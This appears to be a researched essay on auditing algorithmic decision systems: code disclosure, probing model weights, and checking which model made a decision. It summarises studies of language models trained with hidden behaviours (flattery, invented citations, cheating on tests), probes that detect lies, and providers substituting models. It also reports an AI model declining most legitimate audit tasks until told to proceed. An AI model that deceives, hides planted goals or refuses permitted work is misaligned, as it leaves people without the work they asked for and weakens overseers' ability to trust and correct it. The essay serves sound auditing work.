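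A newer dispute concerns an AI system that matches unemployed people with job offers. Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026) reports that the regional government of Galicia and its transparency commission have refused to share the system's model. They argue that publication would deprive them of their "return on investment", and they cite unspecified security problems. Civio has gone to court again. It was right to ask for the model, because if the system learned its matches from past data, an order limited to source code, like the one in the BOSCO case, could leave out the part that ranks the candidates.

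### The hidden function in New York's DNA software

Code review did find a serious defect in the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner used in more than 1,300 criminal cases to assess whether a suspect's DNA was present in a mixture from several people. Katyal complains that courts too often deny defendants the source code of software that helps convict them, and courts denied defendants FST's code for over five years. In 2016, federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered the city to let the defence in one case examine the code under a protective order.

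Nathaniel Adams, an engineer working for the defence, found a function in FST that the medical examiner had not disclosed. At each of several places on the DNA, FST divided the probability of the evidence if the suspect had contributed by its probability if a stranger had contributed instead. It then multiplied these ratios. A ratio below 1 favours the suspect.

The hidden function dropped a place from the calculation if the DNA variants found there were together very common in the population. Suppose the ratios at three places are 10, 6 and 0.2, which multiply to 12. If the program drops the third place, the result is 60, and the evidence against the suspect looks five times as strong.

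*The Right to Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect on 439 samples from the medical examiner's own validation study. The function dropped data in 104 of them, or 24%, and skewed the results towards including people whose DNA was not in the sample. The medical examiner's office has defended the program's results, and the study does not show that any particular defendant was innocent.

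The review worked because people had written the whole calculation into the code. Adams also had an official account of the method to compare with the code, and the later researchers could run the program to measure the effect of what Adams had found. If FST had been a neural network, reading the code could still have exposed a line that discarded data before they reached the network, but it could not have shown that the network had learned to ignore the same data.

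### The argument that disclosing code is neither necessary nor sufficient

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known argument against relying on source code, which is that even experts often cannot predict a program's behaviour by reading it. For a learned model, much of the decision rule isn't in the code. A published file also doesn't prove that the organisation used that file. When a program relies on chance, the code can be fair and the outcome still rigged. An official could, for example, run a visa lottery repeatedly until a friend wins.

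Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, went unreported for about two years even though anyone could read the code.

Kroll and colleagues also argue that disclosure is unnecessary, because cryptography can provide some assurance without it. Before making any decisions, the lender would publish a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope containing the decision rule. With each refusal, it would supply a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets a checker confirm, without seeing the sealed rule, that it produced the result. The aim is what they call procedural regularity, which means fixing one rule in advance and applying it to everyone.

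That protects against favouritism, but it would not have helped the widows whom BOSCO refused. A proof of procedural regularity would have confirmed that BOSCO applied the same rule to every widow, even if the rule was wrong. A proof can also cover a chosen property, such as whether the rule uses age as an input, but someone has to think of the property first, and reading the code is a good way to find properties to check. The system's owner also has to build the proofs into the system, so they do little for people contesting decisions by programs already in use.

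Code alone is not enough to contest a decision, but that is a poor reason to withhold it. Code reveals choices that the owner's description may leave out, such as Rotterdam's unused test for bias, and a challenger can check the owner's statements against it. For example, if the training code counted each default five times, it would disprove the lender's claim that its score is a probability. The Spanish court ordered disclosure so that outsiders could test the ministry's account.

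Source code is more useful for disproving some claims than for confirming them. If a lender says it does not use postcodes but the code passes a postcode to the network, the claim is false. If no postcode appears in the code, the network could still have learned to use other inputs, such as the branch where the person applied, as a substitute.

### X's recommendation code

The social network X has published the code behind its main feed twice, once for a version with many hand-written rules and once for a version with far fewer, which makes it a good test of code disclosure for a learned system. On 31 March 2023, the company, then called Twitter, released much of the code that chose posts for the "For You" feed. A neural network with about 48 million weights estimated how likely a user was to like, repost, reply to or report each candidate post. Other code multiplied each probability by a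 fixed number and added the results to get a ranking score.

The company did not release the network's weights, its training data or the code for recommending advertisements. But it published the multipliers in use at the time, which included 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report. A 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would add 0.185 to a post's score, while a 0.1% chance of a report would subtract 0.369. Outsiders could therefore see how the company valued different reactions, but they could not calculate the score of any real post, because the probabilities came from a network whose weights were unpublished.

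Readers also found rules that were not learned from data. One multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts, by default by four for users who followed the subscriber and by two for other users. Staff could change these defaults through settings outside the published files, so readers could see that the company had built a boost for subscribers but not how large it was on a given day.

Within hours, readers noticed that the code labelled posts by Elon Musk, the company's owner, and posts by Democrats and Republicans. The company said it used the labels only to collect statistics, and removed them. Readers could see from the published code where the labels fed into other programs, but not whether staff had used the statistics to adjust the feed in Musk's favour, because that would have happened in meetings and experiments.

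On 20 January 2026, X's parent company, xAI, published code for a redesigned feed. A larger network, adapted from the company's Grok language model, now ranks posts mainly based on each user's past actions. According to the accompanying notes, the company has removed every hand-engineered feature and most hand-written rules. xAI listed the reactions that the network predicts and showed how the code combines these predictions. It did not publish the production network's weights, the training data or the values of the multipliers, so outsiders learned less about which reactions count most than they had in 2023.

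Musk had promised a new release every four weeks. Frequent releases would help a user contest how the feed treated a post, because the relevant code is the version that ran on the day of the post, but they would not make up for the missing weights. Suppose a user suspects that the feed demotes posts containing links to other websites. In the 2023 code, a reader could search for a hand-written penalty, and finding none would have been some evidence against the suspicion. In the 2026 design, the network could have learned to rank such posts lower without any hand-written rule about links, so finding no penalty in the code would be very little evidence.

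## Examining the weights

A user who had the weights of X's ranking network, and some account histories to use as input, could score the same post with and without a link. This would answer the question that the 2026 code leaves open. Goyal and colleagues note that companies resist letting outsiders look inside their models, to protect trade secrets and personal data. It therefore matters whether someone who has the weights can prove errors that queries would miss.

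### What an auditor can do with a copy

An auditor who runs the lender's network on their own computer can test it as often as they like without the lender seeing the tests, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's model file. Suppose a network takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible applications. Trying them all would take about 12 days through an interface that accepts one query a second. A laptop can run a network with 3,651 weights on all of them in seconds, and the auditor then knows every decision the network can make. Exhaustive testing soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. With 40 yes-or-no inputs there are about a trillion possible applications, and a real input such as income can take thousands of values.

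Gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input, let the auditor search without trying every combination of inputs. In the three-input network from the earlier counterfactual explanation, the gradient for income is score × (1 − score) × weight, or 0.57 × 0.43 × 0.5 = 0.12 per $1,000 of monthly income. An extra $100 a month would raise this applicant's score by about 0.012.

Someone with only query access has to estimate these rates by changing one input at a time, which takes four queries here. A colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels contains 120,000 numbers, so estimating all the rates would take 120,001 queries, or 33 hours at one a second. An auditor with the weights can compute all 120,000 rates in a single backward pass through the network. The auditor can then alter the photograph slightly in the direction that most favours a false match, recompute the gradient and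 repeat. Casper and colleagues describe many query-based attacks as inefficient versions of this procedure. The procedure is harder to use on text, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount and the gradient is only a guide to which words to try.

The auditor can also record the network's intermediate values. Suppose they suspect that the lender's network works out applicants' ethnicity from their postcodes. They run several thousand applicants of known ethnicity through the network, save the 50 values from its second layer for each one, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict ethnicity from those values. If no probe does better than chance, the network is unlikely to be using ethnicity, since the score depends only on those 50 values. Casper and colleagues give a similar example about a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. A successful probe shows that the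 values contain information about ethnicity, but not that the score depends on it, so the auditor should then change the values and see whether the score changes.

Finally, the auditor can train the network further. Casper and colleagues recommend this for finding abilities that a developer has tried to remove, because harmful ones can return after training on a few examples. In the lending dispute, an auditor could relabel the late payers who eventually repaid, continue the training and count how many refusals become approvals. This test, like any calculation of error rates, would require past borrowers' records as well as the weights, because the weights contain no record of who repaid.

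### What has to come with the file

An auditor who runs the weights incorrectly will get wrong scores and may not notice. The most detailed recent account of what else an auditor needs comes from research on electricity grids. Grid operators must calculate how much each power station should generate to meet demand cheaply without overloading equipment. This calculation is slow, so researchers train neural networks to approximate it. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, audited 17 such systems, two of them released with trained weights. The table applies their list of requirements to the lender.

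| What must come with the weights | In the lender's case | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and code that runs it | Two layers of 50 units, and the curved function they use | The auditor cannot run the network |
| Preparation code | How the software computes the debt share and fills empty fields | The network receives inputs that the lender would never send |
| Normalisation figures | The average and spread used to rescale each input | Scores shift |
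| Column order and units | Income first, in thousands of dollars a month | The network reads debt as income |
| Meaning of the output | A high score predicts repayment, not default | The auditor mistakes refusals for approvals |
| Software versions | The numerical library that the lender uses | The same weights give different answers |
| Scope of the training data | Which kinds of loan and borrower it covered | The auditor tests the network on cases it was not meant for |
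| A worked example | One application, its prepared inputs and its score | The auditor can't check their own set-up |

Normalisation is easy to overlook. Networks usually train better when each input has an average of about 0 and a spread of about 1, so the preparation code subtracts the average and divides by the spread. Suppose the lender's code uses an average income of 3.2 and a spread of 0.8 (both in thousands of dollars a month). The applicant's recorded income of 2.4 becomes (2.4 − 3.2) / 0.8 = −1. The weight for rescaled income is 0.4, so income contributes −0.4 to z, and the score is 0.57 as before.

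An auditor who lacks the lender's figures might use the average from their own sample of applicants, say 2.8. The income then becomes −0.5 and contributes −0.2. That raises z from 0.28 to 0.48 and the score to 0.62, so the auditor wrongly reports that the network would have approved an applicant whom it refused. One worked example from the lender would have exposed the mistake.

Software versions can matter even more. Some of the grid networks take eigenvectors as inputs, which are lists of numbers that summarise how the grid's junctions connect. Reversing every sign in an eigenvector gives another valid eigenvector, and numerical libraries differ in which one they return. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair had trained three networks with one library on graphics chips, then reran the same weights on the same 200 cases with a different library on an ordinary processor. The average error rose from 0.0125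 to 0.0885, about seven times as high. A lender's inputs are unlikely to include eigenvectors, so a change of library should usually have a much smaller effect on its scores.

### A fault that nobody planted

Peng and Jagadeesan Nair tested whether a network's answer depends on how the problem is written down. They described the same grid in different ways, for instance by renumbering its junctions or listing its lines in another order, and checked whether the predictions stayed the same. A lender could run a similar check by listing an applicant's two debts in the opposite order. Like paired tests, these checks don't require knowing the right answer.

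Each of the 17 systems failed at least six of the 13 tests. GridSFM-Open is one of the two released models. Changing the row order changed the generating cost implied by its predictions by a median of 23.4% of a conventional solver's cost. The predictions also broke the grid's physical limits, so this change does not represent money that an operator lost.

Anyone who can query the model can discover such a discrepancy, but the researchers needed more than queries to find its cause. In one case, they ran GridSFM-Open on a grid and on a renumbered copy, then replaced intermediate values in one run with the matching values from the other, one group at a time. Replacing the first group only reduced the discrepancy from 30.477 to 30.471 on their scale. Also replacing the values that describe loops in the grid cut it to 0.00005. The discrepancy therefore came mostly from the program that prepares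 the inputs, and the source code contained a counting bug and three fragile design choices. The researchers have not yet tested a repaired version.

When Peng and Jagadeesan Nair replaced the weights of both released models with random numbers, the overall verdicts on the 13 tests stayed the same. An auditor with only the source code could therefore have found which tests the models fail. With the trained weights, an auditor could also measure how large the discrepancies were in the released models. Training had usually made them larger.

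### The argument that queries are not enough

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor cannot do a rigorous audit through queries alone. Their main reason is that a query can show that a fault exists, but without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can show that it doesn't. In the three-input lending network, the weight for age is −0.017, so anyone who reads it knows that a 62-year-old always scores lower than a 45-year-old with the same income and debt. An auditor with only query access could test a million such pairs and prove this only for those pairs. However, Casper and colleagues acknowledge that scaling up this analysis of weights to large networks is an open problem.

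They also argue that query results can mislead. The findings depend on what the auditor thought to ask. A developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Explanations based on queries are unreliable too, because changing inputs and watching the output often doesn't show what caused a decision.

Casper and colleagues also object that queries test a whole system at once. If the lender's software refuses everyone who has ever disputed a bill, queries will reveal the refusals but not whether the network or a hand-written rule is responsible. That matters for fixing the system, but the applicant loses the loan either way. If a hand-written rule is responsible, an auditor with only the weights would be worse off, because the network would give a disputing applicant a good score and the auditor would see nothing wrong. They therefore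 ask for code, documentation and data alongside the weights, and warn that a weak audit can do harm by giving regulators and the public false confidence.

Their paper reviews techniques and doesn't measure how much better auditors do with each kind of access. An exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite seems to support the case for examining the weights. A team with a language model's weights and training data found an objective that the developers had hidden in the model, while a team limited to queries did not. But because the successful team had both the weights and the data, we can't tell which made the difference.

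### Three audits with varying access

To separate the effects of an auditor's resources, Goyal and colleagues varied the number of queries, the auditor's computing power and how much of the model the auditor could inspect. In each experiment, the auditor was a neural network, a probe that learned its task from examples with known answers. The probe's size represented the auditor's computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the raw score or word probabilities, then the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

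| | Fairness gap | Falsified answers | Lies by language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights |
| What the probe had to do | Estimate the gap between two groups | Spot an answer computed for a different input | Spot a reply that is a lie |
| Measure | Average error (lower is better) | AUROC | AUROC |
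| More queries or transcripts | Cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 | Helped up to about 100 per model | Added 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |
| More internal access | Cut the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Raised AUROC from about 0.50 | First hidden layer added 0.13, each further one 0.01 or less |
| A larger probe | Cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10 | Rarely helped | Added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

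In symbols, the fairness gap is

Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|

where f(x) is the model's prediction, A marks the group and E means the average. The researchers trained classifiers with five inputs on artificial data, rewarding a large gap in some and penalising it in others. The probe saw between 4 and 100 queries with the model's answers, half from each group. The reduction of 0.04 to 0.10 from more queries applies to probes with about 10,000 weights or more.

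The result makes sense because an auditor can compute the gap from the model's outputs alone and is limited mainly by how many outputs they have. With only two people in each group, a simple average mostly reflects chance, and seeing the hidden layers does little to correct for that.

In the second experiment, the developer cheats by returning the network's answer for a different applicant. When an auditor submits an application from a 62-year-old, for example, the lender might return the answer for a similar applicant aged 45. A probe given only the yes-or-no answer had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries it was trained on, because "approved" is a believable answer to almost any application. On average, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first hidden layer 0.05. The first layer probably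 helps because it is closest to the input and still carries traces of the application that produced it.

These gains depend on how carefully the developer cheats. Goyal and colleagues had chosen substitutes that the model classified about as confidently as the real input. When they instead used the nearest input with the opposite answer, its raw score was usually close to the dividing line, and a probe given the score detected nearly every substitution. Their figures are a minimum, since another auditing method might do better with the same access. For example, the probe used one answer at a time, whereas a person could look for contradictions between answers.

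For the language models, Goyal and colleagues used an existing set of transcripts in which a model was instructed either to tell the truth or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model, when told to deceive, gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. With no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts, it reached an AUROC of 0.90. With one hidden layer, it reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000.

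The text alone is not enough, partly because a false sentence can look the same whether the model is lying or mistaken. The benefit of access to the hidden layers varies between models. Full access raised the probe's score by 0.21 for Mistral's model but only by 0.08 for Google's Gemma, where the probe already did well with the text. A rule that sets the level of access based on tests of one model could therefore be too strict or too lax for another.

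The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, such as a model denying that it knows something when a user states a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models lied by changing their usual answer under pressure, the probes for two models did no better than guessing, and access to more of the model tended to make the results worse. The likely reason is that the probes had partly learned to detect instructions to lie. The 0.98 figure is therefore a poor guide to how well such a detector would work on a deployed chatbot, whose lies nobody has labelled in advance.

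Goyal and colleagues tested access to intermediate values that the developer supplies, not possession of the weights. This difference matters a lot when answers are falsified. An auditor who holds the lender's weights can detect a substituted answer without a probe by running the 62-year-old's application and comparing the results, provided the lender has handed over the weights it actually uses.

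### GPT-6 Astra as the auditor

Few challengers can afford an expert to read a network's weights, so an AI model that could do it would help. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested this on networks that predict whether a patient will die within a month of a brain haemorrhage. They simulated the patients, so they knew what each network should have learned. The networks had between 105 and 38,401 weights, a range that includes the lender's invented network of 3,651. Some contained a planted relationship, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes 6, and others contained none.

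The main auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In some runs, it had the weights as text and no tools. In others, it could write and run short calculations, either with the weights loaded or with only a function that returned the network's predictions. Having only the function still amounts to query access with no practical limit, because one calculation can score thousands of invented patients.

| | Weights as text, no tools | Calculations with the weights | Calculations with queries only |
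|---|---|---|---|
| Planted relationship found, 3,457 weights | 4 of 6 runs | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Planted relationship found, 38,401 weights | Not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Wrongly scored group found | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| False alarm on a network without that fault | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Without tools, Astra found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. On larger networks, it reported that it could not do the arithmetic and instead described how the network behaves around one typical patient. When it could run calculations, it found the relationship in all 39 runs on networks that had one and did not falsely report one in any of the 21 runs on networks that had none. Having the weights made no measurable difference.

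Of these tests, the one involving the wrongly scored group in the table is closest to a real dispute. Liu and Yang trained a network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, as can happen when families take dying patients home. These women made up about 4% of patients. The faulty records lowered the network's prediction for them by 1.60 in log-odds, dividing their predicted odds of death by about five. A woman with a true risk of 40% would appear to have a risk of 12%.

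Astra was given no method for finding such a group. It created an artificial population in which each yes-or-no characteristic was equally common, and fitted a simple model in which every characteristic adds a fixed amount to the risk. It then looked for people whose predictions differed from that model's. It identified the group almost exactly in all six runs in which it could do calculations, including three in which it had only query access.

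An ordinary script did nearly as well. It fitted the same simple model and tried every combination of up to three characteristics, with an optional age limit. In under a second, it found women farmers over 70, which was the right group with the wrong age limit. Two other OpenAI models made the same mistake about age, and a third missed the group. The comparison favours the script, because Liu and Yang wrote it knowing what kind of group they had planted. A challenger who already suspects that a network underrates self-employed people of a certain age could use a similar script instead of an AI model.

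Only one task required the weights, and Astra did worst on it. Liu and Yang asked Astra to edit the network so that the affected women's log-odds rose by 1.6 and everyone else's stayed the same. In its best-controlled runs, Astra raised the women's log-odds by 1.48 to 1.49 but also shifted other patients' predictions by an average of about 0.2. A script raised the women's log-odds by 1.51 in 0.2 seconds and shifted the other patients' predictions by 0.13.

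When given a one-sentence instruction and no tools, the AI model Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, often arguing that the question had no unique answer. It stopped refusing when told to choose a sensible interpretation and continue. In each network with no planted relationship, Astra also listed between three and eight "unexpected" ones, which were real but tiny irregularities from training. It reported their sizes correctly, but a challenger who copied the list into a complaint without the sizes would be easy to refute.

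### Planted behaviours in 56 language models

A chatbot accepts any text, so nobody can cover its possible inputs as Astra covered those of a small clinical network. If examining a network's inner workings helps anywhere, it should help here. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

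The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It questioned each version, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and succeeded if one was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model with each of 13 sets of tools.

With plain chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all based on queries, raised this to 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0%. Each used a second language model to write up to 100 varied prompts at once and returned all the replies. Letting the agent make the same kinds of query itself brought no improvement, because it made them too rarely or without much imagination.

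Tools that examined the model's internal values did less well. On the easiest group of models to audit, five such tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for plain chat and 86.6% for the best query tool. One tool, which shifted the model's internal values in a direction associated with honesty, lowered overall success to 22.3%, partly because the altered model reported faults it did not have and the agent wasted time on them.

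Tools that examine a network's internal values did help with particular behaviours. One version criticised proposed laws on AI, and in one group of tests the agent noticed this in only 1 of 16 runs with plain chat. A tool that breaks internal values into labelled features drew its attention to regulation, and it noticed the criticism in 8 runs. It noticed in 14 runs with a tool that describes internal values in sentences, and in 15 with the best query tools.

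For other behaviours, none of the internal tools helped. One version of the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with it, but succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The invented users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic, so the agent compared how the model treated people from different companies.

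This tool counts as query access, but an ordinary chat window does not accept prompts in that form. It also does not allow the method behind the 58.0%, which has the model continue raw text. An auditor with the weights can always use both. A company that offers "query access" to a language model should therefore say which kinds of query it accepts, and an auditor should ask for raw text prompts as well as chat.

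Success averaged only 22.2% across all tools on the hardest group of models, so even an auditor who holds the weights can miss some planted flaws. The agent's limits explain some of the failures. For a version that cheated on programming tests, one internal tool pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and puzzles and never tested for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues expect such gaps to narrow as agents improve. Much stronger models than Haiku 4.5 are now available, so the best current agent would probably score well above 58.0%.

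### How far these results apply to deployed systems

The finding that queries are enough to measure a fairness gap should apply to real lenders, because it follows from the definition of a fairness gap. The exact figures from Goyal and colleagues will not carry over, because their probe was trained on 1,155 similar models with known gaps, while an auditor investigating a lender has one network and no known gaps to train a probe on.

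Liu and Yang's result probably applies to many lending and benefits models, which also take a limited number of facts about a person. It is weaker evidence about face recognition. Someone with unlimited queries would miss few faults in a network with 20 inputs and smooth behaviour, but could miss many more when the input is a photograph with 120,000 numbers, where gradient-guided search has its greatest advantage. None of the three experiments tested gradient-guided search on images, or whether further training reveals hidden faults, so those parts of the argument by Casper and colleagues remain open.

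Planted faults could be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Researchers who plant a fault know that it exists and roughly what form it takes, which helps them choose tools and recognise success. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that the narrow training used to plant a fault may leave clearer traces inside a model than a fault that develops gradually. But a lender's mistakes are mostly accidents that nobody has tried to hide, which could make them easier to find. GridSFM-Open's faults were accidents of this kind. Queries were enough to prove the inconsistency, and intermediate values and source code were needed only to explain it. That is one case, but proof is usually enough to contest a decision.

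A lender could fairly cite Liu and Yang as a reason to withhold its weights, but only if it offers comparable query access. Liu and Yang mention another study of small clinical networks, in which an AI model with limited queries and no tools did worse than one that read the weights. Astra had no query limit, could choose its own inputs and received genuine answers. The case for disclosing the weights is much stronger if the lender allows 1,000 queries when the claim needs 3,000, or if the auditor has reason to think the lender is substituting answers.

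## Checking that the disclosed model made the decision

Every test so far assumes that an outsider received the model, data or answers behind the challenger's own decision. This assumption may be wrong if the lender has replaced version 7 of its network with version 8 since the refusal, if a provider routes requests among several versions at once, or if a company answers an auditor differently from a customer.

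There are six main ways to check, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open | What the lender must have done beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated version log | Which version the lender recorded as in use | Whether the entries are true | Recorded every release and withdrawal at the time |
| Published hash | The file handed over is the one the lender fixed on that date | Whether that file made any decisions | Published the hash before the dispute, and kept the file |
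| Replay | The disclosed model reproduces the logged scores | Whether the log is genuine and complete | Kept the weights, code, inputs and exact scores |
| Comparing two interfaces | Whether they behave differently on the test cases | Rare or subtle substitutions | Nothing, if the auditor can reach both |
| On-site inspection | What is running that day | Every other day | Kept release records and backups |
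| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model computed this output from this input | Whether the model and the input are any good | Committed to the weights, and used a version that suits the proof system |

### Version logs and published hashes

If the applicant's decision record shows that version 7 of the model made the decision at 14:02 on 3 March, but the version log shows that version 8 replaced it at noon that day, one of the two documents is wrong and the lender has to explain which. If the lender ran both versions at the same time, dates can't show which one made the decision, so the record of every decision needs to include the version number. A log takes little work to keep, but it contains only the lender's own statements, and staff can edit it later.

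A hash is a short code computed from a file, like the checksum in the Tesla case. With a secure hash function such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice find two files with the same code. The code has 64 characters whether the file contains 3,651 weights or several billion, and changing the weight for age from −0.017 to −0.018 would produce a completely different code. The lender publishes the hash, or deposits it with a regulator, on the day it releases the model. When the lender later hands over a weights file, the auditor computes that file's hash and checks that it matches the original. Nobody can work out a network's weights from the hash, so the lender can publish it without revealing them.

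The lender should also hash the preparation code, the normalisation figures and the threshold, since any of them can change a decision. A short item such as the threshold needs extra protection. There are only 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, so anyone could hash them all and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the threshold before hashing prevents this. Each hash also needs a version number and a start date. Otherwise, a lender that had published ten hashes could later produce whichever of the ten models suited it. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair propose a related scheme, in which groups that keep their weights private could publish test evidence in a signed manifest for others to audit.

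### Replaying logged decisions

A matching hash doesn't show that the file ever scored an applicant. To check whether it did, an auditor can run the logged inputs of past decisions through the disclosed model and compare the results with the logged scores.

The scores may differ slightly even if the model is the same, because computers round after each step. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Solberg notes in *Sable* (2026) that a neural network's results can change with the software routine, the number of requests processed together and the order of additions. In a language model, one such difference can change a word and therefore every word after it.

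For the lender's network, the differences should be tiny, so the auditor might accept any score within 0.00001 of the logged one. The auditor should choose this tolerance beforehand, by running the same test applications on both machines, and then check whether the conclusion holds with a tolerance ten times tighter or looser, as Peng and Jagadeesan Nair did in their audit. A tolerance of 0.01 would be too loose, because a retrained network might give many applicants nearly the same scores. The log also needs enough digits, since a score recorded as 0.57 matches anything from 0.565 to 0.575.

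Replaying a chatbot's answer is harder for outsiders. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the checker needs the weights, the full text that the model received and the random seed used to pick the words. A customer of a company that keeps its weights private never has all three, so only an auditor to whom the company gives access can replay the answer.

### What 200 matching decisions prove

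Suppose the lender's log contains 40,000 decisions from the past year. The auditor picks 200 at random, replays them and finds no mismatch. If a fraction p of all the logged decisions would fail to match, the chance that 200 random picks miss every one of them is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 0.0149

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the mismatch rate is below about 1.5% (3/200, by the rule of three). Almost 600 of the 40,000 decisions could still be mismatches, including the applicant's refusal, so the auditor should replay that decision as well. A single mismatch in the sample would raise the bound to about 2.4% and would need an explanation.

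The calculation works only if every decision was equally likely to be selected, so the auditor has to draw the sample. Suppose another model made 4,000 of the 40,000 decisions. A random sample of 200 would include about 20 of them, and the chance of it including none is less than one in a billion. If the lender picks the 200, it can take them all from the other 36,000. This could happen by accident, for example if staff export a single month when only one version was running.

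Before the auditor draws the numbers, the lender should hand over a hash of the complete log, so that it can't change any entries once it knows which ones the auditor wants. The draw should preferably use a method that both sides can watch, which also protects the lender from an auditor who favours suspicious cases.

To check that the log is complete, the auditor can look for gaps in the serial numbers and compare the totals with the loans paid out and the refusal letters sent. If someone created the log afterwards by running the disclosed model on old applications, it would match the model's outputs perfectly. The auditor should therefore also compare some entries with documents outside the lender's control, such as letters telling applicants their scores.

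A sample large enough for the whole log can be too small for one group. If 10% of applicants are self-employed, about 20 of the 200 sampled decisions concern them, and if all 20 match, the auditor can conclude only that the group's mismatch rate is below 14%. An auditor who suspects that a different model was used for self-employed applicants should sample 200 decisions from that group.

Detecting a second model is also much harder if the log contains only approvals and refusals, without scores. Suppose a second model made 10% of the decisions and agrees with the disclosed model on 95% of applicants. Only 0.5% of the logged outcomes would then differ from the disclosed model's, and a random sample of 200 would include none of them 37% of the time.

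### Comparing the outputs of two interfaces

If the lender provides a test interface, an auditor can check it without the log or the weights. Recent loan applicants submit their recorded inputs through the interface and compare the scores with those in their letters. The lender's network always gives the same inputs the same score, apart from rounding, so one clear mismatch proves that the interface differs from the live system.

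A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so an auditor has to compare patterns of answers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests services that resell access to other companies' models. The method repeatedly asks a model to make simple choices, such as picking a number, because models differ in how often they give each answer. It then compares the answers with those from an interface that the auditor trusts to run the advertised model. Across 16 models, 250 requests were usually enough to detect a complete substitution, at a cost of between $0.003 and $0.048 for the models the researchers priced. However, the test could also flag the correct model if a setting had changed. A positive result therefore shows that two services behave differently, but doesn't identify the cause.

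Partial substitution is harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined an earlier test that compares two sets of answers. The test usually had close to a 5% chance of detecting compressed versions of small models. With larger models, replacing 20% of the answers was enough to make the test no better than chance. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduced a test that detected complete replacement among five open models better than two older ones did.

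*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a stronger test for auditors who have the advertised model's weights. They run the model themselves and calculate how surprising each answer would be if it came from that model. An honest provider's settings tend to raise or lower the surprise of all the answers together, so the method adjusts for a general shift before counting the answers that remain extremely surprising. The table gives the test's power with 200 ordinary requests to a service that advertises Qwen3.8-27B.

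| Substitute | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from another company (DeepSeek) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Smaller model from the same family | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Previous release, from an outside provider | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Previous release, from the developer's platform | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

For each of 26 honest services, the test raised false alarms in no more than 6.9% of simulated audits. In a comparison using short answers, the two older tests had no power to detect 10% substitution when they had to tolerate honest variation to the same standard. But the test has a serious weakness with the closely related models in the last row of the table, where its power against 10% substitution remained zero even after the number of requests was doubled to 400. Disputes about whether a company used version 7 or version 8 also involve closely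 related models, so a clean result from an output comparison is poor evidence in them.

### On-site inspection and trusted hardware

An inspector at the lender's data centre can compute the hash of the live system's loaded weights, compare it with the published hash, and watch the system score new applications. The inspector can also interview the staff who release new versions. But an inspector who visits in June can learn little about which model was running on 3 March unless the lender kept release records and backups from that day.

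Brundage and colleagues sort audits of the most advanced AI companies into four levels of assurance. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings expire automatically when the system changes. Inspecting one small lending network should be much easier than inspecting a whole AI company, but the findings would go out of date in the same way.

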